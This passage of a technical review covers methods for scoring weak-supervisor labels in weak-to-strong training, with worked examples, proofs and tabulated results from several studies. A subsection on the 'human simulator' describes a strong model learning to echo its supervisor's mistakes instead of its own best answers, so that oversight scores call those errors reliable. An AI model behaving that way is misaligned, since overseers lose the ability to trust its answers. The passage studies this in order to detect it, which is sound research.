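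Even a good prior isn't enough if the error rates can vary freely. In the first example, a supervisor that picks A in 74% of the first group and 26% of the second, regardless of which reply is better, would produce the same labels. *InstanT* (2023) includes a proof that three independent noisy labels per example are enough to identify error rates that differ between examples, but two are not. With fewer than three, the developer has to restrict how the rates vary. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) assumes that similar examples have similar error rates, and EM posterior assumes that the rates are logistic functions of the features it uses.

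The problem remains even when error rates are fixed. Bakshi and Maity (2023) prove in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* that noisy labels determine the best classifier only when there are two equally common classes. Comparisons between two replies in random order meet that condition. The best rule is then to choose A wherever the supervisor picks A more often than average. This rule identifies the more likely answer, but the probability that it is correct still depends on the unknown error rates.

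The agents' method reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.78 on chat preferences, but it gave no clear gain in a production test where the strong model's margins were weak.

### An order of work

A sensible order starts with the cheapest evidence:

1. Save the supervisor's probabilities and run the strong base model over the pool with several templates and both answer orders. The same runs supply activations for comparing neighbours.
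2. Count how many labels a combined score could change. Ratner and colleagues compute an upper limit on the benefit of weighting label sources from the votes alone. In one application the limit was 0.3 percentage points, so they used a plain majority vote, which made each run 1.8 times faster.
3. Resample or reword only the questions on which the cheap signals conflict, because repeated samples are costly, as *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns.
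4. Fine-tune the student once and record its losses, and add cross-fitting if it memorizes labels.
5. Try EM posterior only if the base model's margins are clearly informative. Its two rounds need two more fine-tuning runs, each of which took less than two hours with Wen and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter student.

### Checks that need no true labels

Entering one signal twice is a quick test for double counting. If the final probabilities move noticeably, the method is counting the duplicate as new evidence. A method that passes may still double count signals whose overlap is subtler, such as confidence and consistency.

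The developer can also repeat any training with several random seeds and compare the rankings. If the rankings change a lot between seeds, the score is too noisy to use from a single run. Stable rankings can still be inaccurate, because every run uses the same weak labels and pretrained model.

The flipped-label check comes closer to measuring accuracy. The developer reverses a random 5% of yes-or-no labels, recomputes the scores and measures how well they separate the reversed labels from the rest. Each reversed label should keep the confidence the supervisor gave the original. Otherwise the supervisor's probability for the reversed label will be below 0.5, and every reversal will be identifiable from confidence alone, even if confidence can't detect real mistakes.

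Even a perfect score won't reach an AUROC of 1 on this check, because reversing a wrong label makes it right, and the untouched labels include the supervisor's own errors. If the supervisor's accuracy is a, the score's real AUROC is A, and the reversals are as hard to spot as real mistakes, the check should give:

AUROC on reversals = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(A − 0.5)

With a supervisor that is right 75% of the time, a score with a real AUROC of 0.80 gets 0.65 on the check, and a perfect score gets 0.75. A result near 0.5 is a good reason to reject the score. A result above 0.75 means the reversals are easier to find than the supervisor's real mistakes, so the check overrates the score.

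That is likely, since Chong and colleagues found random errors easier to detect than human ones. One of their methods for creating realistic errors is a harder test. They picked an annotator at random, substituted all of that person's dissenting labels, and repeated this until they reached the target error rate. A developer with several weak supervisors can do the same, although some of the substituted labels will be right. The substitutions can't imitate a mistake that all the supervisors share, because none of them dissents from it.

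## Systematic errors that these scores miss

Most reliability scores measure how well a label fits other evidence, such as the supervisor's repeated answers, the labels on similar examples or the strong student's predictions. A wrong label that follows a learnable rule can fit all this evidence as well as a correct label. The student's prior knowledge sometimes exposes such mistakes, but when that knowledge conflicts with the weak labels, unlabelled data cannot show which is right.

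### One rule among 1,000 labels

Suppose a supervisor compares two answers to each of 1,000 questions and labels the better one "longer" or "shorter". In 300 lopsided pairs, one answer is at least twice as long as the other, and the supervisor always picks the longer one, which is correct for 200 pairs and wrong for 100. It judges the other 700 pairs on quality and makes 100 scattered mistakes, so its overall accuracy is 80%. The table gives invented but typical values for each group of labels.

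| | 600 correct, ordinary pairs | 100 scattered errors | 200 correct, lopsided pairs | 100 rule errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's confidence | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Matching samples of 10 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Matching neighbours of 10 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Trained student's loss | 0.15 | 1.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Strong model's probability for the label, before fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

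The first four scores expose the scattered errors but give the rule errors the same values as the correct labels in lopsided pairs. The supervisor is confident in the rule errors because a large difference in length makes its choice easy. Its labels agree across repeated samples and rewordings because the longer answer stays longer however the developer phrases or orders the pair. A second supervisor helps only if it doesn't share the preference for longer answers.

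Suppose a weak supervisor picks the longer answer in all 300 pairs where one answer is much longer than the other, and 100 of those labels are wrong. A student trained on these labels has low loss even on the wrong ones, because it learns the rule from all 300. Cross-validation gives much the same result, since every fold contains examples of the rule. The wrong labels also match their neighbours' labels if the representation puts these pairs close together. If it grouped pairs by which answer was better, regardless of length, the wrong labels would tend to differ from their neighbours' labels. A correctness predictor trained on another task could also find these errors, provided that the supervisor made the same kind of mistake there.

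Neighbour agreement ranks every scattered error below every correct label, but the rule errors outrank 600 correct labels and tie with the other 200, so the overall AUROC is only 0.56. Keeping the top 900 labels raises purity from 80% to 89%, but stricter selection lowers it again, to 80% for the top 500 and 67% for the top 300.

The strong model can do better if it can already do the task. Suppose that before fine-tuning it picks the better answer in 90% of pairs, regardless of length. On the lopsided pairs, its predictions differ from 90 of the 100 wrong labels and 20 of the 200 correct ones, so 82% of the labels they differ from are wrong. This fails if the model also favors long answers, or if the developer records its predictions after it has learned the supervisor's rule.

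Training rewards the student for learning to pick the longer answer in lopsided pairs. A student that always picks the better answer matches 800 of the weak labels. A student that picks the better answer in ordinary pairs and the longer answer in lopsided pairs avoids the scattered errors but repeats the systematic ones. It matches 900 of the labels, although its true accuracy is 90% instead of 100%.

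Real models also repeat many of their mistakes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that written reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. In one test it describes, on the hard science questions in GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed. In other work it describes, reasoning raised models' confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones.

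### Students that copy their supervisors

In the example, the imitating student agrees with 90% of the weak labels, but only 80% of them are right, so at least 10 points of that agreement must come from copied errors. Burns and colleagues found the same sign of imitation in their original experiments. With ordinary fine-tuning, students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. This happened on language tasks, chess puzzles and chat preferences, with models of every size.

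The copying also began early. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. A student can learn a rule from earlier examples and apply it to later ones without memorizing individual labels, so a low loss in a single-epoch run doesn't rule out systematic error.

Burns and colleagues measured how much further training hurt the student by stopping when its accuracy on true labels was highest. This raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points on chat preferences and 15 on language tasks. A developer without true labels could instead stop when the student best predicts held-out weak labels, but on language tasks this gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping with true labels.

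Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited fine-tuning data. If so, a large student's disagreement with a label is useful evidence that the label is wrong, but only as long as the supervisor's errors remain hard to learn.

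Researchers tested whether students trained on a supervisor's labels copy its systematic errors, using supervisors whose errors they could control. Supervisors and students were both linear classifiers trained on a model's activations for the science questions in SciQ. Each supervisor used only the first k activations, while the students used all of them and could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly. The students were only slightly more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right, which means they copied many of their errors.

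When Burns and colleagues replaced these labels with true labels, flipped at random to give the same accuracy, the students became much more accurate than their labels. In a third test, they combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 activations. The students were roughly as accurate as this supervisor had been before the flips. As in the example of the 1,000 labels, training removed the noise and kept the learnable errors.

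In full fine-tuning, the kind of error also affected how soon students began to copy it. Students trained on labels from a real small model often improved for a while before copying its errors. They began copying much sooner when the wrong labels were those on the longest prompts, and often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. A developer who watches the student's loss therefore has the least time to catch the errors that are easiest to learn.

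### Predicting what a person would say

Human supervisors may be easier to imitate than small-model supervisors. Future models will probably predict what people think and say very well, because they learn from a lot of human text. A student trained on human labels might then learn to give the answer a person would give instead of its own best answer. Researchers call this failure the human simulator.

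A student that answers truthfully and one that simulates its human supervisor differ only where the supervisor is wrong. In those cases, the weak labels match the simulator's answers. The simulator therefore has a low loss, predicts held-out labels well and agrees with the supervisor, so every score based on these signals rates the supervisor's mistakes as reliable.

Burns and colleagues note that their strong models had not learned in pretraining to imitate weak ones. They consider this an important difference from the problem they wanted to study, and it may make their results too optimistic. To test the extreme case, they added the weak model's answer to every prompt and asked what the strong model thought, so the strong model could match every weak label by repeating that answer. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With an added loss that rewards the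 strong model for confident predictions of its own, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

Real prompts can contain clues to the supervisor's answer, though they rarely contain the answer itself. For example, if a person tends to approve of answers that sound certain, a student can predict that person's labels from tone alone.

### When another feature is easier to find than the truth

Whether the strong model disputes a false rule depends partly on what it learned in pretraining. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied this with small models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The outcome was the share of probability on the correct solution:

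share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(each possible wrong solution)]

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, but smaller models did not favor correct solutions. When one consistent false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, models of every size averaged 48.8% or less. These scores fell a little below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter.

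The result did not hold for every false rule. When a rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, the 86-million-parameter model's share on the correct solution was 55.6%. In models of 0.4 to 3 billion parameters, that share fell from 55% to 43% when the model could learn which wrong answer each problem would get. These models are tiny and were trained on artificial data, but the results suggest that pretraining on contradictory text may filter out scattered falsehoods better than consistent ones.

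Developers also need a way to elicit the strong model's knowledge. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that draw true-or-false judgements from a pretrained model without true labels, and methods trained on easier labelled tasks. For each grade-school mathematics problem, they gave Llama 3.1 8B one correct and one incorrect solution, and added an irrelevant feature to one of the two at random.

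When the prompt said that a character agreed with one solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation shifted most accuracies by less than 5 points, and changing the tense shifted most by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's opinion is more salient to the model, so methods that search the model's predictions or activations tend to find that opinion instead of the truth.

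Naming the desired feature in the prompt often didn't help. When prompted for factual accuracy on LIAR, a set of political statements, all the methods except ensembles of one kind of probe gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When prompted to detect sexually explicit comments, most methods gave labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Combining several predictors, or adding training on an easier labelled task, helped only in some cases.

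The methods also assigned about as much confidence to political opinions as to mathematical claims. A weak label could therefore receive a high reliability score even when the question has no correct answer.

Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, but their results suggest that the strong model's predictions before such training, or a direction found in its activations without labels, may not be an independent check. If the supervisor and the strong model both respond to the same salient feature, their agreement is weak evidence that the label is correct.

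The strong model can also disagree with correct labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a set of labels that is coherent according to the model. In one test, the correct choice between two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing because the model had no information about this arbitrary preference. If a supervisor correctly applied such a preference, a developer who relied on the strong model would discard many correct labels.

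### Mistakes that people make

Some of the errors people make when labeling are scattered, and others follow rules. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) collected labels from three crowd workers for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong. The researchers divided each true class into five clusters of similar images and found that workers confused classes at different rates in different clusters. Differences this large would have been extremely unlikely if errors had depended only on the true class.

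Wei and colleagues then produced artificial errors with the same average rate of confusion between each pair of classes as the human labels. Ordinary training was 6.0 percentage points more accurate with these artificial errors than with one set of human labels. The gap was 9.0 points for another set, which used a wrong human label wherever there was one, so that 40% were wrong. Networks trained on human errors also became confident in wrong predictions more readily.

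Methods designed for noisy labels narrowed the gap. It was 0.9 and 2.6 points on the same two sets with a later version of Co-teaching, and below half a point on both with DivideMix. On CIFAR-100, even ordinary training lost only 1.2 points. A test with artificial errors can therefore badly overestimate how well a method will work, though human errors are not always harder to handle than artificial ones.

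Models reproduce some human labeling errors that were not in their training data. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, trained 1,500 networks on the CIFAR-10 labels. They took the wrong labels and an equal number of correct ones, and left a random 30% of this set out of each network's training data. For each label, they compared how often networks predicted it with and without it in their training data.

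In one study, human labels contained more errors that networks usually predicted even without training on those examples than labels with artificial class-dependent errors did. Cross-validation would treat these wrong labels as reliable. Many of the mislabelled images also lay in tight clusters in the representation of CLIP, an image-and-text model, so their close neighbours would support the wrong labels too. The wrong label was often that of the nearest other class, such as "horse" for a cluster of deer.

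Lim and colleagues suggest using the labels of 100 neighbours instead of 10 to 50, so that images outside the cluster can supply the correct class. This works only if the cluster is small. In the example of the 1,000 labels, a lopsided pair could have 299 neighbours all labelled "longer".

*An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues, 2023) tested several detectors, all starting from CLIP, on artificial and human errors. The table gives F1 scores for finding wrong labels.

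| Detector | CIFAR-100, 30% artificial errors | CIFAR-100, 40% human errors | CIFAR-10, 17% human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own predictions | 0.686 | 0.779 | 0.770 |
| SimiFeat | 0.723 | 0.770 | 0.884 |
| TracIn | 0.715 | 0.774 | 0.914 |
| Confident learning, whole model fine-tuned | 0.753 | 0.744 | 0.881 |
| Confident learning, linear classifier only | 0.851 | 0.739 | 0.866 |

TracIn estimates how strongly training on a label changes the model's loss on that same label. In the first column of results, all the mislabeled examples in a class have the same wrong label. F1 depends on the share of wrong labels, so the columns aren't directly comparable, but the order within each column is informative.

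On CIFAR-100, the linear version of confident learning was best with artificial errors and worst with human ones. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that its predictions resembled the human annotators' more closely than the other methods' did. CLIP's own predictions, which never depended on the noisy labels, went from last to first. However, the differences on human errors were small, and CLIP's own predictions came last on CIFAR-10. Avoiding the noisy labels helps only if the model is accurate enough on the task without them.

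### Two worlds with the same data

Better detectors cannot remove the basic difficulty, which is that the same data can fit different sets of correct labels. The shorter answer may be better in 100 of the 300 lopsided pairs, as before. But the longer answer could instead be better in all 300, perhaps because the developer wants thorough answers, with the strong model wrongly biased towards brevity. The questions, weak labels, repeated samples and model predictions would be identical in both cases, so any score computed from them would be identical too.

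Suppose a method gives each of the 100 labels in question a score of s. Their Brier score is s² in world A, where they are all wrong, and (1 − s)² in world B, where they are all right. Whatever s is, at least one of these values is 0.25 or more, and only s = 0.5 keeps both from exceeding 0.25. Collecting a million more unlabelled pairs would not change this.

A method that gives these labels a high or low score therefore relies on an assumption. Trusting the supervisor's confidence favours world B, while trusting the strong model's disagreement favours world A. Either assumption may be reasonable, but the evidence for it has to come from outside the unlabelled pool.

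A few true labels can distinguish world A from world B if the developer chooses the right labels to check. The strong model disagrees with 110 of the labels on lopsided pairs. In world A, 90 of these are wrong, and in world B none are. If an expert checks five of the 110 at random in world A, the chance that all five are right is about one in 8,000. A random sample from the whole pool would need 22 labels for a 90% chance of including at least one rule error. Checking disputed labels can't reveal mistakes that the strong model shares.

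The two-world example from Li and Cai mentioned earlier shows that the same data can also call for opposite decisions about training. Let u, z and v be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Two supervisors give these answers:

supervisor 1 = 2u + z + v

supervisor 2 = −2u + z − v

The student can represent u and z but not v, so after training on supervisor 1 it answers 2u + z. The true answer is ½u + v in one world and −½u − v in the other. Because the three variables are independent, an answer's average squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients in its difference from the truth.

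| True answer | Supervisor 1's squared error | Its student's squared error | Best weight on supervisor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 1.5² + 1² = 3.25 | 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25 | 5/8 |
| −½u − v | 2.5² + 1² + 2² = 11.25 | 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 8.25 | 3/8 |

Training on supervisor 1 hurts in the first world and helps in the second, but the inputs, both supervisors' answers and both students are the same in the two worlds. Li and Cai prove that without true labels, any method for deciding whether the student improves on the supervisor must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

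### Accuracy and value to the student

The same arithmetic shows why the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one to learn from. Suppose the truth is u. A supervisor that answers u + 3v has a squared error of 9, but its student drops v and makes no errors. A supervisor that answers 3u has a squared error of 4, and its student makes the same error.

In one set of Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they were structured.

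These results cover linear students, such as a linear classifier on frozen activations, trained with squared-error loss and the same learning rule for every supervisor. Full fine-tuning of a language model is not linear. Li and Cai's experiments are also all synthetic, so they don't show how often accuracy is a poor guide to value in practice. The argument from worlds A and B does not depend on linearity, because it only requires two sets of true answers to be compatible with the same data.

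The same distinction applies to individual labels. In the example of the 1,000 labels, correcting every scattered error would leave the imitating student's accuracy at 90%, while correcting the rule errors could raise it to 100%. Deleting the labels with rule errors instead of correcting them might not be enough. The longer answer would be right in every remaining lopsided pair, so the student could still learn to prefer it.

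True labels can also show how much weight each supervisor should get. In Li and Cai's setting, the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and not on the size of the student's representation. With m supervisors and n true labels, the expected excess squared error from choosing imperfect weights is at most:

v₀²(m − 1) / n

Here v₀² is an upper limit on the average squared value of the true labels for any input. With five supervisors and v₀² = 1, 100 true labels keep the expected excess at or below 0.04. This bound applies to methods that give each supervisor one weight. Scoring individual labels may take more true labels, because a supervisor can follow different rules on different groups of examples.

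### Warning signs and their assumptions

A developer can look for several signs of systematic error, each of which depends on an assumption that the unlabelled pool cannot confirm.

| Warning sign | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The student agrees with held-out weak labels more often than the supervisor is right | The developer knows the supervisor's accuracy on these examples |
| The strong model disputes a group of labels before fine-tuning and accepts them afterwards | The strong model was right about the group before fine-tuning |
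| A simple feature, such as length, predicts nearly every weak label in some group | The true answers do not follow the same feature |
| The supervisor changes its answer when the developer edits an irrelevant feature | The edit does not change the true answer |
| Larger students agree with the supervisor less than smaller ones do | Larger students know the task better |
| Sampled true labels show lower accuracy than the scores predict | The experts are right, and the sample includes the affected examples |

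Failing to find these signs is weak evidence that the labels are sound. A developer can test only the features they think of, and a strong model that makes the same mistake as the supervisor will agree with the wrong labels. If larger students are also better at predicting the supervisor's labels, their agreement with it may rise with size even when they are capable of answering correctly.

Finding a rule that the supervisor follows also doesn't show which of the resulting labels are wrong. In the example, the developer could pad the shorter answer in each lopsided pair with harmless text until it was much longer than the other. If the supervisor then switched its choice in nearly all 300 pairs, length must have decided its original labels, even though 200 of them were right.

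The developer could next have experts check a sample of the lopsided pairs. If two thirds of the sampled labels were right, a score of 0.67 would be calibrated for the group as a whole. If the sample also showed that the strong model was usually right when it disagreed, the developer could score the disputed labels separately from the rest. In world A, 18% of the 110 disputed labels are right, compared with 95% of the other 190.

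## Which scores worked in weak-to-strong experiments

A score that misses some systematic errors can still be useful if it detects enough other mistakes. In weak-to-strong experiments, selecting labels by the supervisor's own confidence has given mixed results, sometimes worse than selecting labels at random. Correctness predictors have done better, but they are trained on true labels, which the simpler scores don't use. The largest gains come from methods that AI agents developed, but it is unclear how much the scores within those methods contribute.

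### Direct and indirect tests

Researchers can test a score directly by comparing it with withheld true labels, or indirectly by checking whether it helps a student model. A score can pass one test and fail the other. As Shi and colleagues required more agreement among a supervisor's ten answers, the remaining labels became steadily more accurate, but at the strictest cutoff one student did worse than its supervisor.

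Many studies test these scores only indirectly. For instance, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) weighted a small model's judgements of chat replies by the model's confidence, and measured only the students trained on them. The table compares this experiment with others that used a score to select or weight weak labels.

| Study | Score | Supervisor → student | Task | Direct test | Student test |
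|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Yang | Entropy over reworded prompts | Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 13B and others | Commonsense, exams, ethics, mathematics | Accuracy fell as entropy rose | Beat no filter in 14 of 16 cases |
| Shi and colleagues | Agreement of ten samples | Llama 3 8B → 70B, Deepseek 7B → 67B | Mathematics | Purity rose with the cutoff | Best at 30% or 70% agreement |
| Afzali and colleagues | Confidence margin | OPT 125M → 1.3B, Qwen2.5 0.5B → 7B | Chat preferences | None | Weighting beat keeping the top 30% |
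| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Answer probability | OLMo 2 1B → up to 13B, Qwen3 0.6B → up to 14B | Multiple choice | None | 0.1 points above random selection |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Trust function | Same models | Multiple choice | AUROC 0.69 to 1.00 | 2.4 points above random selection |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | P(IK) | Qwen 1.8B → 14B | Science and reading questions | AUROC 0.79 to 0.89, for the student's answers | Selection added 0.6 to 1.6 points |
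| EleutherAI | Neighbours and probes | Qwen1.5 0.5B → Llama 3 8B | 21 language datasets | None | Worse than using all labels |
| *DC-W2S* | Agreement of labellers and neighbours | Several Qwen3 models → Qwen3 4B | Steps of biological reasoning | None | Helped on one task, unclear on another |
| Wen and colleagues | Five scores inside larger methods | Qwen1.5 0.5B → Qwen3 4B | Chat preferences | None | PGR 0.62 to 0.93 |

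The student results can't be ranked against one another because they have different baselines. Li and Cai prove that none of these three results implies another: improving on the supervisors' combined labels, beating the best single supervisor, and matching a student trained on true labels.

### What recovery measures

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report student results as recovery, which is calculated like performance gap recovered (PGR) but uses the student's accuracy before training as the baseline instead of the supervisor's accuracy. Either measure can be much higher than the other. On five multiple-choice benchmarks, OLMo 2 13B averaged 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on random weak labels and 81.2% after training on true labels. Its recovery is 0.12, but its PGR would be 0.83 because its supervisor averaged only 43.1%.

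On chess puzzles, the same student scored 0% before training, 38.3% with random weak labels and 54.5% with true ones. Recovery was 0.70, but PGR was only 0.38 because it counts only gains above the supervisor's score of 28.5%. Untrained models often failed to write a valid move, so much of a student's recovery could come just from learning the format.

The true-label comparison also differs from the usual one in PGR. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the true-label student on only as many examples as the other methods selected, at most 2,000 per multiple-choice benchmark. A recovery of 1 therefore means that the selected weak labels were as useful as the same number of true labels. A student trained on true labels for the whole pool might do better.

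### Multiple-choice questions

Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing labels for eight students. One method uses internal confidence, which is the supervisor's length-normalized log-probability, and a variant computes it with five worked examples in the prompt. Another method keeps labels on which two supervisors agree. A third keeps the answers that a publicly available reward model rates highest, using the strongest of three such models on each benchmark. The last method uses trust functions, their predictors of correctness.

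The table gives the average gain over random selection in percentage points. It lists OpenBookQA and the two ARC benchmarks separately because their questions may have been in the trust function's training data.

| Selection method | All five benchmarks | OpenBookQA and ARC | SciQ and SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Internal confidence with five worked examples | +1.5 | +1.9 | +1.0 |
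| Agreement of two supervisors | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Reward model | −0.6 | +0.6 | −2.4 |
| Trust function | +2.4 | +3.2 | +1.3 |
| True labels | +2.4 | +3.2 | +1.4 |

Training on true labels beat training on random weak labels by only 2.4 points, so no score could improve results much. The trust function achieved nearly all of that gain, but a quarter of its total gain came from one student on one benchmark. Training on random weak labels lowered OLMo 2 13B's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 65.4% to 54.2%, while training on labels the trust function selected raised it to 78.8%.

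In these experiments, the supervisor's confidence was almost useless without worked examples. Adding five examples made it much more useful, and on SciQ and SocialIQA it came within 0.3 points of the trust function. The examples may have improved the supervisor's answers as well as its confidence. Either way, confidence with examples is easy to try before training a predictor.

Selecting labels on which two supervisors agreed helped the larger OLMo students but lowered the average accuracy of the three largest Qwen students by about a point. Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't report what fraction of the labels selected by agreement or confidence were correct, so it is unclear whether these methods selected too many wrong labels or selected correct labels that taught the students little.

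### Chess puzzles

On chess, confidence did better. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles each student solved with Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor. For the difficulty-matched control, the researchers chose weak labels at random but kept the same mix of easy and hard puzzles as in the trust function's selection.

| Student | Random | Difficulty-matched | Internal confidence | Verbalized confidence | Trust function | True labels |
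|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.6 | not tested | 11.5 | 7.3 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 24.8 | 23.0 | 17.9 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 29.7 | 36.9 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 35.9 | 37.5 | 33.4 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Internal confidence outperformed random selection for four of the five students, and for Qwen3-4B it also outperformed the trust function. Verbalized confidence did worse than random selection for every student except Qwen3-4B.

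The easier mix of puzzles accounts for most of the trust function's gain for the 1.7-billion-parameter student, about a third of it for the 4-billion-parameter student, and none of it for the two largest students.

Small differences in this table mean little. With trust-function labels, Qwen3-1.7B solved 27.4% of the puzzles after training on 25,000 examples, but 25.4% after training on 50,000. More data of the same kind shouldn't normally hurt, so random variation in training could explain a gap of two points. The study's significance tests account for chance in the choice of test questions, but not for this variation.

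Selecting mostly correct labels did not guarantee a good student. With OLMo 2 1B as the supervisor, 93% of the labels the trust function selected were correct, almost the same as the 95% with Qwen3-0.6B. Yet OLMo 2 13B solved only 41.5% of the puzzles after training on the selected OLMo 2 1B labels, compared with 54.5% after training on true labels. The selected puzzles may have been too easy to teach the student what it lacked.

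The researchers also built a chain in which each student then supervised the next larger one. Qwen3-14B reached 48.2% at the end of the chain, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model supervised it directly. With random selection, the chain reached 39.1%.

### Mathematics

The first four rows below give accuracy on AIME competition problems, and the last gives accuracy on MATH problems. All the students were trained with reinforcement learning.

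| Supervisor → student | Before training | Random | Internal confidence | Verbalized confidence | Trust function | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3-4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 18.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 27.1 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 26.5 | 27.4 | 28.4 |
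| Gemma 3 1B → Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 44.2 | 51.1 | 51.7 |

Internal confidence did worse than random selection in three of the five rows, and verbalized confidence did worse in four. But the random baseline was stronger than one a developer could build without true labels, because Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the supervisor's measured accuracy at each difficulty level to decide how many problems to draw from that level.

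The study includes a Llama experiment because Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards in reinforcement learning are wrong. This experiment is the study's clearest evidence that the choice of labels can determine whether training helps at all. Training on randomly selected labels or on the supervisor's most confident ones left Llama worse than before, while training on the 500 labels selected by the trust function raised its accuracy by 5.3 points. That gain is a recovery of 0.89 under the study's own formula, but the published figure is 0.92, which is what PGR would give.

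A 72-billion-parameter reward model that specializes in mathematics beat the trust function for Qwen3-4B, at 23.3%, and came slightly behind it for Qwen3-8B under the Qwen3-4B supervisor, at 27.5%. But a developer with such a strong reward model would have little need for a 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor.

### The advantage of source labels

Unlike random selection and internal confidence, trust functions need true labels from a source task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test how much a student gains from training directly on those labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, this training produced most of the gain on two of three benchmarks.

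The advantage is clearest on chess. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested the predictor's design by training it on 50,000 labelled puzzles from the same collection as the unlabelled ones, and the students also trained on 50,000 puzzles. A developer with that many true labels could train the student on them directly, which would probably give OLMo 2 13B about 54.5% instead of the 41.5% it reached through the trust function. For Qwen3-14B, the trust function would still work better.

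### Confidence as a weight

Afzali and colleagues kept every label and used confidence to decide how much each one counted. They trained a small model on human preferences to give every chat reply a score, then had it label new pairs of replies. If d is the difference between the two scores, the weight of the label is:

weight = 2 × [1 / (1 + e^(−d)) − 0.5]

A difference of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, a difference of 1 gives 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91, so near ties have almost no influence on training.

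Each student's score was how often a separate reward model preferred its reply to the one it would have given before preference training. Averaged over three datasets and two pairs of models, the score was 72.3% with weighting and 68.5% with only the most confident 30% of labels kept. Weighting also needs no cutoff, and the best cutoff differed between datasets.

Weighting also beat an earlier method that trains on all weak labels equally, by 5.2 points on average, but the two methods train their supervisors differently. On the combined chat dataset, the earlier supervisor's labels matched human preferences only 52% to 53% of the time, compared with 63% to 64% for the new one. A cleaner comparison keeps the supervisor fixed and uses weights that range only from 0.5 to 1. For the Qwen models, these flatter weights gave 69.4%, compared with 72.7% for the original weights.

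All these results come from single training runs. The measure is also only loosely related to whether the labels are correct. On the combined dataset, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.2% when trained on weighted weak labels and 71.1% when trained on human labels for the same examples, even though the human labels were the standard for judging the supervisor's accuracy.

### Anthropic's automated research

The methods that Wen and colleagues' AI agents developed achieved much higher PGRs than existing methods on the same task. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was to choose the better of two chat replies. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

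- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the confident ones
- drawing out the strong model's own judgements without labels
- training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor

The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23, so training on confident labels alone recovered at most 23% of the gap.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. Each started from a different, deliberately vague research direction and shared its findings with the others. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The table lists five of the methods that Wen and colleagues outlined.

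| Method | PGR | Reliability score | Other components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe agreement | 0.93 | Whether an unsupervised probe agrees with the label | Training for consistency, 16 combined students |
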